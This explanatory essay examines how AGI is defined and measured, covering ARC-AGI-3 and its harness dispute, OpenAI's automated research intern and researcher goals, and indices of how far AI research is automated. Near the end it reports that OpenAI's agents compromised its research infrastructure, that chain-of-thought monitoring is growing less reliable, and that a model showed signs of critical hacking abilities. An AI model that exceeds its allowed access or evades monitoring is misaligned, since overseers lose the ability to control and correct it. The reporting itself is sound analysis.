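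This list overlaps with the CHC domains but differs from them in ways that would change a system's results. Speed accounts for a tenth of the AGI score, whereas Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Only the CHC list includes mathematics as a separate category, and only Burnell and colleagues' list includes metacognition as one. Both teams drew on decades of research into human thinking, which evidently does not lead to a single list.

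The proposed evaluation first tests a system on many tasks that its developers have not seen. A large sample of adults then does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. If 1,000 adults took the memory tests and the system beat 620 of them, it would be at the 62nd percentile for memory. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty, with an estimate of the uncertainty in each.

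This comparison is the main difference from the AGI score. Burnell and colleagues say that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Unlike a mark out of ten, a percentile also shows when a task is too hard for most people.

A profile can still set a higher standard than it seems to. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties is likely to perform well in many real situations. If the ten abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to correlate, so the real proportion would be higher, but many ordinary people would still be below the median on at least one. *A Definition of AGI* likewise acknowledges that a score of 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered every tested area,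 and that a college degree would not be enough.

Tools can also change what a test measures. If a test of historical knowledge allows internet searches, it measures how well the system searches. Burnell and colleagues accept this drawback of testing whole systems because people will use the whole system, and outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest of it. They define faculties by what a system can do, however it does it, so they have less reason than Hendrycks and colleagues to reject a workaround.

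The framework can't yet show how close any system is to AGI. Its published profiles describe three imaginary systems, and its authors say that much of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition lacks good tests. They call the list of faculties a starting point, expect AI systems to develop abilities outside it, and accept that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines. They also say that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work, and that cognitive tests cannot replace trials of a system in the job it will do.

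### Learning efficiency and the ARC puzzles

Testing a system on a long list of abilities mostly shows what it can already do. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar card game and end up equally good at it, one after three rounds and the other after three hundred. A test of their final skill would rate them equally, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner has shown more intelligence.

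Chollet's paper came with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require almost no knowledge, and each has a different rule, so memorising answers should not help. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles, and language models made little progress until developers trained them to reason at length before answering.

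The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, came to suspect that newer models were benefiting from a shortcut, in which a developer has a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code for turning the puzzles' numbers into colours in its reasoning, although the prompt neither gave the code nor mentioned ARC. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

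ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a different kind of test. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games use no language and only basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and other agents. Most of the games are private. One public game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by moving around and seeing what happens.

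Scores depend on the number of actions a player takes. If a human baseline player completes a level in *h* actions and an AI system takes *a*, the system's score for the level is roughly (*h*/*a*)². A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, an unfinished level scores zero, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score, so the score measures how much experience of the game a system needs, not how much computing it does.

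The foundation would call a system AGI if it could learn every skill people can, as efficiently as they do. When the test appeared, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among leading models, at 0.50 per cent.

The foundation states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but this doesn't mean that every person can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for a level comes only from people who completed it. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in making the human score look modest, but an average well below 100 is expected under these rules.

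### The harness dispute

Because an ARC-AGI-3 game can last for hundreds of moves, a system's score depends heavily on what it can remember. The foundation's original policy was to give every model the same short prompt and no special software, known as a harness. It feared that if people who knew the games built the harness, the score would reflect their intelligence instead of the model's. In an early trial, a harness from researchers at Duke raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at zero on another.

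OpenAI objected in July 2026 that this simple set-up put its models at a disadvantage. After each move, the software discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its reply. It also deleted the oldest messages when the record became too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises older messages instead of deleting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

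Chollet accepted part of the objection. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considered general settings fair if they are available to all of a developer's customers, but ruled out any harness that was built for the test or contained knowledge of its format.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize therefore published two sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. On the games used for the official results, Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

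Memory had a much larger effect than the amount of reasoning. With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on its reasoning setting. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, including "none".

OpenAI used the higher figure in its launch announcement and claimed that Astra had saturated the test. Many reports then compared the 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake and gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7 per cent against 7.8 per cent. That is still a very large improvement in about two months.

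Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW reports that it uses documented features any developer can call. TNW also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 per cent to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so better software also helps models other than OpenAI's.

The lower score is better for comparing models with each other, because every model plays under the same conditions. There is a good case for using the higher score to compare models with people, because the human testers didn't have to forget their reasoning after each move, and letting a model keep its own reasoning gives it no information about the game. The foundation partly disagrees because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

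Giving a model more tools also weakens the comparison with humans. In another trial, Astra could write and run code, and for the maze game it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, and treats Astra's results in that trial as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

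### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

With the Provider Adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize accepted that Astra had surpassed human efficiency on ARC Prize's measure. It said it had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when they solved a game. It called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

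The foundation had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, whereas many real problems have none of these properties. Mastering an unfamiliar maze in twenty moves shows efficient learning, but the definition refers to any skill a human can acquire, and the test covers very few of them. On the day the results appeared, OpenAI's president welcomed journalists to the "AGI era". Mike Knoop, another co-founder of the foundation, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

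"Efficiently" can also mean several things. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra therefore needed less experience of each game than people did but cost roughly 27 times as much. Counting moves also leaves out what a model learned before the game started, which may include far more text and practice than any person could get through in a lifetime. It is therefore debatable whether the model learns faster or starts better prepared.

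Critics can reasonably accuse the foundation of moving the goalposts, since it has replaced its test twice as AI systems improved and is now planning another. It replies that the tests are meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which it openly calls a moving target. This position is consistent, but it means that passing the current test can never qualify a system as AGI. The ARC series is therefore the reverse of one reading of Turing's imitation game, because failure is supposed to be informative and success is not enough. The harness dispute makes failure less informative too, because GPT-5.6 Sol's low score came partly from software that discarded the model's reasoning.

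By November 2026, ARC-AGI-3 no longer separated the leading models very well. ARC Prize's *Results* then listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The table omits the harness used for each score, though its figure for GPT-6 is evidently from the Provider Adapter. Other recent models did very badly. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, despite scoring 89 per cent on the original ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Skill at the older puzzles therefore does not guarantee skill at the games, even though both are supposed to test the ability to handle something new.

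### AGI as an artificial scientist

ARC Prize is considering how its next tests could measure recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, which would bring the tests closer to research. Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, had already defined AGI in terms of research in a 2025 overview of the field, which treats intelligence as a form of adaptation and AGI as an "artificial scientist".

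The goal of building an automated AI researcher follows from definitions of AGI based on learning. A scientist often faces a question that nobody has answered, so remembering the textbook isn't enough. She has to decide what to investigate, form a hypothesis, choose an experiment that could prove it wrong and change her mind if it does. A player in an ARC-AGI-3 game does something similar on a tiny scale, pressing a key to see what moves and then testing a guess about why. But the game's designer has made sure that there is a rule to find and a way to win, whereas a scientist can spend years on a question that turns out to have no useful answer.

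The most obvious objection is that very few people are scientists. A nurse or a bus driver who has never designed an experiment is still generally intelligent, so the definition seems to set the standard well above human level. A defender could answer that the definition refers to the capacity to investigate unfamiliar things, which people use when they work out why a car won't start, rather than to the profession. In that case the definition needs a test of everyday investigation, and a list of published discoveries would be poor evidence. A system might also make discoveries in one field by searching through millions of possibilities but adapt poorly to another field.

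An artificial scientist in Bennett's sense would have to cope with whatever problem it met, from a contaminated cell culture to a strange telescope reading, but an automated AI researcher only has to improve AI systems, and its developers can prepare it for that work in advance. Bennett's proposal also makes the ability to do research part of what AGI means. This conflicts with *A Definition of AGI*, in which Hendrycks and colleagues put a system that does all of AI research in a separate category and allow it to arrive before AGI.

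## OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028

OpenAI set goals of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced both on a livestream on 28 October 2025. OpenAI says it reached the first goal on time, and outsiders can check part of that claim against data it has published on how its staff use AI.

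### The livestream of October 2025

Asked on the livestream when AGI would happen, Altman said that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that AGI would be a process lasting a number of years. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as saying that OpenAI aimed to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and to "define what that means rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

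Like Turing, Altman replaced a vague question with a narrower one. But unlike Turing, who described his imitation game before predicting how well machines would do at it, Altman gave the date first and left the definition for later.

On the same day, OpenAI announced its revised agreement with Microsoft, which still depended on a declaration of AGI. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) reports that OpenAI also completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation that day. The conversion gave the company new ways to raise money, and an ambitious goal with a date is useful when talking to investors.

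Pachocki described the automated researcher as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", according to TechCrunch. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, the intern was supposed to speed up human researchers significantly, while the automated researcher would run independent projects. Pachocki expected to reach these goals by continuing to scale up deep learning, especially by giving models more computing power while they work on a problem so that they can reason for longer.

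In a post on X, Altman warned that OpenAI might completely fail to reach the goal, but said the public ought to know about it because the possible effects were so large.

OpenAI had a reason to choose AI research over another difficult profession. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Pachocki write that they expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. They also want AI systems to help with alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend, which they consider a hard research problem in itself. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published nine days after the livestream, OpenAI recalls that many at the company found it strange how little daily life changed after AI passed an earlier milestone, the popular version of the Turing test.

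### The research intern

On 6 September 2026, three days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

"Well-defined" excludes much of what makes research difficult. In the earlier example of teaching a model mathematics with easy problems first, a person would still have to choose the question and decide how to test it. The rest may then be a well-defined task of training two small models on the same problems in different orders, comparing their scores and reporting the result. A system that can do this meets the description of the intern, even if it would never have come up with the question.

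The word "can" is less clear. It could describe a system that has completed one three-day task, but a manager who said that a human intern can do such tasks would usually mean that the intern could be relied on to finish the next one. The definition also doesn't specify how much direction a person may give. A supervisor could write one paragraph of instructions on Monday and read the results on Thursday, or could correct the agent every half hour.

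The definition measures the length of tasks by a skilled researcher's working time. It doesn't compare the quality of the work with anyone's, although the name suggests a comparison with a student on a summer placement. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, did make a direct comparison in July 2026, when he told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. His opinion is informed, since he works with such models, but it is one employee's opinion about his employer's product.

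### Measures of use

OpenAI published several measurements with the announcement. Some could help show whether the intern exists, but others measure only how much the staff use AI agents, which are programs that carry out coding and research tasks over many steps.

| Measurement | Result in the September report | Bearing on the definition of the intern |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time | 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August | Use only |
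| Daily spending per researcher, at list prices | More than $600 at the median; more than $7,000 at the 90th percentile | Use only |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest in August since records began in January 2025 | Indirect, since more computing power also allows more experiments |
| Success by length of task | Generally rose from January to July | Direct |
| Human intervention | At least one in over half of successful tasks of four to eight hours | Direct, since it concerns the amount of human direction |
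| High-level planning | A minimal fraction of what agents write | Little for the intern, much for the researcher |

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. The figure of 3.1 means that agents ran for about 25 hours for every eight hours of human work, which is possible because one person can run several agents at once and those agents can start others. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of "research output", but OpenAI counted running time, so an agent that spends the whole night failing to fix a bug adds at least one workday to the total. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) likewise cautions that the number may sound like three additional researchers. The figure can also understate what agents contribute, because an agent may finish in an hour something that would take a person a day.

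The human side of the ratio is also broader than the word "researcher" suggests, because OpenAI applies the term to every member of its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

Spending has the same weakness as running time. OpenAI calculates it from the prices it charges customers, not from what it pays itself, and a badly written agent that rereads the same files will cost more than an efficient one. Use is growing fast. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports a 124-fold rise since December in the agent output of a typical research employee. In OpenAI's second report under the main title *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, the median researcher's spending had reached $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile $23,000. Both figures are compatible with agents that are very good at research,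 or with mediocre ones that are cheap enough to run in large numbers.

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research. Agents write the code and start the runs, so researchers can try ideas they wouldn't have had time for. But OpenAI points out that its computing power has also grown considerably since 2025. Ten experiments on a badly chosen question may also teach a team less than one on a good question.

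Declining use of OpenAI's internal help services is a smaller piece of evidence than the spending, but a more persuasive one. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that took over the traffic. People presumably stopped asking their colleagues because agents were solving their problems, which suggests that agents are useful for well-defined technical work, though mostly for jobs much shorter than a few days.

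OpenAI also sorted the agents' work by type, using a list of AI research tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and found that high-level planning made up very little of it. The measure is rough because it counts the text agents produce. Deciding to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the code for an experiment takes thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did a lot of it. OpenAI says directly that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, which is stronger evidence that agents do little of the planning.

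### Measures of success

OpenAI used an AI agent as a classifier to review sessions in which researchers had given other agents real work. The classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed to do it. OpenAI then compared success rates for tasks of different lengths, excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Real tasks are a good basis for judging an intern, and most AI benchmarks don't use them, but the method may favour the agents. OpenAI excluded uncertain cases, which may include much of the more difficult research, because it is much harder to tell whether an interpretation of an experiment is right than whether a program runs. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and they are unlikely to spend long writing instructions for a task they expect an agent to fail. The times are also estimates, because nobody timed people doing the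 same tasks by hand.

In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The system can still qualify as an intern, because the definition allows for human direction and human interns need help too. But the kind of intervention matters, since answering a question about which dataset to use is ordinary supervision, while finding the error that made all the results worthless means doing part of the task.

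Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, read the same data much more cautiously. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, summarises his view that agents can still automate only short chunks of the research process. Theo Jaffee, another commentator, noted that agents hadn't fully automated even the smaller tasks. In September, the same blog published Naam's guest post *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, about whether AI could improve itself at a runaway pace. He estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

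Naam and OpenAI can both be right about the September data. An agent that needs help with most day-long tasks can fit the definition of an intern, and Naam is arguing against people who expect such agents to become far more powerful very soon. His reading is more of a problem for the March 2028 goal, which requires agents to complete larger projects, presumably with less help.

The November report is more useful than the first because it gives success rates for work that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, unaided success rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. These are large improvements, but eight hours is only one working day, and the definition of the intern mentions tasks of a few days.

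In the October figures, success fell by about a quarter, from 46 to 35 per cent, when the length of the task roughly doubled. If each further doubling had the same effect, agents would complete about 20 per cent of tasks that take three working days, though an estimate based on two data points could be quite wrong. A success rate of one in five might still be useful if a researcher could run the agent several times and easily pick out the good result. However, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

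Success rates also varied widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar reports rates for some broader categories between August and October: 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. OpenAI calls this pattern "jagged". It matters most for work that needs several steps in a row. If an agent had to launch a run, monitor it and analyse the results without help, and its chances at each step were independent, the rates of 35, 79 and 58 per cent would give it about a 16 per cent chance of completing all three.

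According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Success rates will rise even without better models if researchers have learned which jobs suit agents, but the rates will understate the models' improvement if researchers now hand over harder jobs.

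This uncertainty also affects Naam's second article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses the newer data to estimate a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Naam finds that at 80 per cent success, the horizon for OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's benchmark results predict, and more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress. He argues that benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work messy because they need tasks that a computer can mark. That is a good explanation for why agents do worse on OpenAI's real work than on METR's tests. It is less certain that the slow growth is real, because METR gives each new model a fixed set of tasks, while OpenAI's researchers could change theirs every week.

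OpenAI's researchers evidently value the agents highly. In the November report, they gave a median answer of 40 per cent when asked how much of their team's staff they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and 30 per cent when asked the same about its computing power. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers also said they would rather work with OpenAI's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. This is closer to a comparison with a human colleague than anything in the September report, but the poll was small, the choice was hypothetical, and the engineer had to use an old model.

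### Whether OpenAI had a test for the intern

OpenAI announced the intern's name and deadline almost a year before it said it had reached the goal. Part of the definition was also public by March 2026, when *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that the intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days. OpenAI therefore didn't invent that phrase in September to fit its results.

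As far as is known, OpenAI did not publish a set of tasks, a required success rate or a limit on human help before the deadline. Its September post also does not make clear which of its measurements decided whether the target had been met. OpenAI may have had an internal test with an agreed pass mark, but outsiders cannot tell, and they could not have predicted from its public statements whether a success rate of, say, 30 per cent on three-day tasks would count.

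The six questions for any milestone make the gaps easier to see.

| Question | Automated research intern | Automated AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| What is done? | Well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a few days | Larger research projects (2025); progress on deep learning and alignment (2026) |
| Compared with whom? | A skilled researcher, but only to measure the length of a task | Not specified |
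| With how much human help? | "Under human direction", with no limit on the amount | Autonomous (2025); "under human supervision" (2026) |
| How reliably? | Not specified | Not specified |
| Judged by whom? | OpenAI, from its own measurements | Not specified |
| By when? | September 2026 | March 2028 |

A test for the intern would not have been hard to design. OpenAI could have collected a hundred research tasks that had each taken a member of staff two to four days, written instructions for them, and published what percentage agents had to complete and how many corrections they could receive. Researchers who hadn't seen the agents at work could then have judged whether each result was usable. The test would have been expensive, but a company that spends thousands of dollars a day on agents for some of its researchers could probably have afforded it. Models improve so quickly, though, that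 the tasks might have looked too easy within a few months.

In October 2025 Pachocki expected the intern to speed up research significantly. That would also have needed its own measurement, but the September 2026 definition mentions only the tasks the system can do. OpenAI does say its findings fit "the broader impression many of us have internally" that agents are meaningfully accelerating research. It adds that overall progress probably won't keep pace with figures such as code written or experiments run, because other parts of the process become bottlenecks.

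The evidence supports a modest version of OpenAI's claim. Its agents do many well-defined tasks that would take a person several hours, often with some help, and its researchers would give up a lot to keep them. It is much less clear whether the agents can regularly do tasks that would take a person a few days, which was the most demanding part of the definition.

### From "autonomously" to "under human supervision"

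OpenAI's description of the automated AI researcher has changed more than the date has. In October 2025, OpenAI described a "true" researcher that would deliver larger projects autonomously. In March 2026, according to Heaven, Pachocki had in mind "a whole research lab in a data center", with many agents that could keep working indefinitely, and OpenAI had made building this its "North Star" for the next few years.

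In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki published a softer version of the target. They still list building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, but describe it as a system that can "increasingly automate" research while remaining steerable and accountable. They write that by March 2028, OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems "in tandem with" its own researchers. By September, OpenAI's aim was a system that "can work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment".

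These statements don't necessarily contradict each other. A doctoral student has a supervisor but may work alone for weeks between meetings, and an AI researcher could be autonomous and supervised in the same way. Kahn still describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. But if "supervision" means watching every step, the system would not fit most people's idea of an autonomous researcher.

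The June wording is the easiest to satisfy, because what counts as a "significant fraction" depends on how people measure research. By August 2026, a year and a half before the deadline, agents at OpenAI were already running for three times as many hours as its staff worked. AI systems were therefore doing well over half of the research if it is measured in hours of work, but very little if it is measured by the ideas behind new models.

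Infobae describes in detail some evidence about those ideas from the November report. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the report, some of these researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

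Interviews like these depend on memory, and people may tend to credit themselves, but the interviews are more relevant to the 2028 goal than the hours or the spending. Researchers also told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which questions and results deserve more work. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure, which may explain the uneven progress. A developer can automatically check whether a program passes its tests and reward the model when it does. Good taste in research may take months to become apparent, and even then experts can disagree about it. If Pachocki is right, the intern was the easier goal because its tasks were well-defined, an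 advantage that won't simply carry over to the researcher.

### Whether OpenAI wants to get there

An automated AI researcher could help build its own successor, so the goal is closely connected with recursive self-improvement (RSI). Willison (2026) remarked on the day of the September posts that RSI seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI", and that one of the posts used the abbreviation without even explaining it. But OpenAI has not dropped the older term. In its June plan, it also promises to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI".

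OpenAI gives several reasons for automating research, such as cheaper AI and better defences against dangerous systems, but says these "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It also admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full RSI safely. In November it added that its reports should not be taken as a sign that it intends to pursue full RSI.

Pachocki's essay of 6 September is harder to reconcile with this caution. He writes that OpenAI focuses its research on RSI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and that it gives less priority to improving its models at mathematics because he considers RSI and automated alignment research more urgent. Yet he doesn't think that greatly accelerating AI research is "the right collective action", especially in the short term. He is distinguishing what one company does while its rivals keep going from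 what all of them should do together. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards.

Kahn finds Pachocki's argument circular. Pachocki's strongest reason for quickly training much smarter models is to defend against other dangerous AI, which means responding to powerful AI by building even more powerful AI. The position isn't quite a contradiction, since someone can want better defences and also want everyone to slow down. But every competitor could use the same reasoning, and if they all did, nobody would slow down first.

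OpenAI restricted its own research during the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure in the incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it imposed further restrictions on Astra because of early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

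In the week after that second decision, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the affected research fell by another 59.2 per cent. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of that drop. OpenAI's researchers had largely moved their work to models that the new rules didn't cover, so restricting one model did not reduce research by a similar amount.

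Future restrictions could still delay the automated researcher. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before they act, and Pachocki says the company's ability to rely on this is diminishing. He expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how well developers can monitor their systems. A system that could run a large research project but could not safely be left alone might therefore meet the 2026 description of the goal but not the 2025 one.

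In September 2026 OpenAI said it was making "strong progress" towards its March 2028 target, and no change to the date was publicly known by late November. Some outsiders expect more powerful AI at around the same time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research and development in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to that existed by the end of 2028, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Full automation would go well beyond OpenAI's current wording, which still includes a human supervisor.

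## Counting how much AI research is automated: Epoch AI's levels and Anthropic's index

OpenAI's 2028 target and the full automation of AI research are both single milestones. An alternative is to divide the research into tasks, rate how much of each task AI does, and track the ratings over time. Like Nilsson's employment test, this gives a fraction, but it counts tasks, which are much smaller than jobs. Epoch AI proposed a list of tasks and a rating scale in June 2026. In September, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the scale to its own work and reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development.

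### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) begins by criticizing how people predict when AI will automate AI research. Forecasters usually extend a trend, such as the growth in computing power or in the length of task that models complete in METR's tests. Epoch AI argues that they rely on these trends because they are easy to measure, and that the trends leave out much of what researchers do. A benchmark can include fine-tuning a small language model, but it is much harder to build one that tests whether a system can coordinate five projects at once, in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success.

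Economists who study automation already have a list of tasks for the wider economy in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of about 1,000 occupations. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task it lists for them is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. That task covers almost everything an AI engineer does, so it can't be used to tell which parts of the job AI has taken over.

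Epoch AI therefore wrote a more detailed list for AI companies, based on earlier literature and brainstorming. It has over sixty tasks in six categories, which Envisioning lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The categories follow the research cycle, from deciding that a question is worth the computing power to communicating the result to colleagues.

Each category has subcategories, which contain the tasks. "Run", for instance, covers monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of computers healthy, and keeping finished models working reliably for customers. The list separates parts of a task that AI would plausibly automate at very different times. More care went into tasks that require research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

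Epoch AI's earlier study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, also divided AI research into six areas, based on how researchers described their own work. One area, studying other people's work, is not a separate category in the 2026 list. The interviewees disagreed widely about how fast automation would come, but their predictions all focused on software engineering.

### The six levels

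The scale runs from 0 to 5, or AL0 to AL5 in Anthropic's version. The last column of the table illustrates each level with an example of monitoring a training run. These examples are not Epoch AI's.

| Level | What AI does | Example: monitoring a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | An engineer watches the graphs and fixes every fault |
| AL1, marginal | Helps now and then, without changing how people work | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
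| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and checks everything | AI summarises the overnight logs, and the engineer checks the summary and looks for faults |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions | The engineer notices a fault, tells AI which causes to investigate, and chooses the repair |
| AL4, leads | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves | Asked to keep the run healthy, AI finds the fault and prepares a repair, which the engineer approves |
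| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI repairs the run during the night and restarts it without asking anyone |

The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is the hardest to draw. An engineer might give an agent one general instruction and then correct it eight times before it finishes. A rater could call that supervision (AL4) or close direction (AL3). Epoch AI admits that the ratings are quite subjective and hopes that others will find better methods, such as tests that companies run internally.

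The levels are ordered but not evenly spaced, so an average level would mean little. Moving from AL0 to AL1 may save an engineer a few minutes, while moving from AL4 to AL5 removes the last person who could stop a mistake. Reporting how much work reaches a given level is safer.

Epoch AI's ratings are its own judgements of how far current AI can automate each of the sixty-odd tasks. A company that rates its own work measures something slightly different, because its staff may still do a task themselves that AI could lead, out of habit or because they don't trust the result.

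### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic published its figures on 17 September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements for the public to follow: how much AI research and development AI performs (the R&D Automation Index), how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype. To build it, Anthropic examined internal records of its work, including Slack messages and other documents. It then used its own Claude models to rate the work on Epoch AI's scale, so Claude was assessing its own role in that work.

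| Level | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AL5 | None |
| AL4 | 26 per cent, up from under 1 per cent in February |
| AL3 | About 64 per cent or more, by subtraction |
| AL0 to AL2 | Under 10 per cent |

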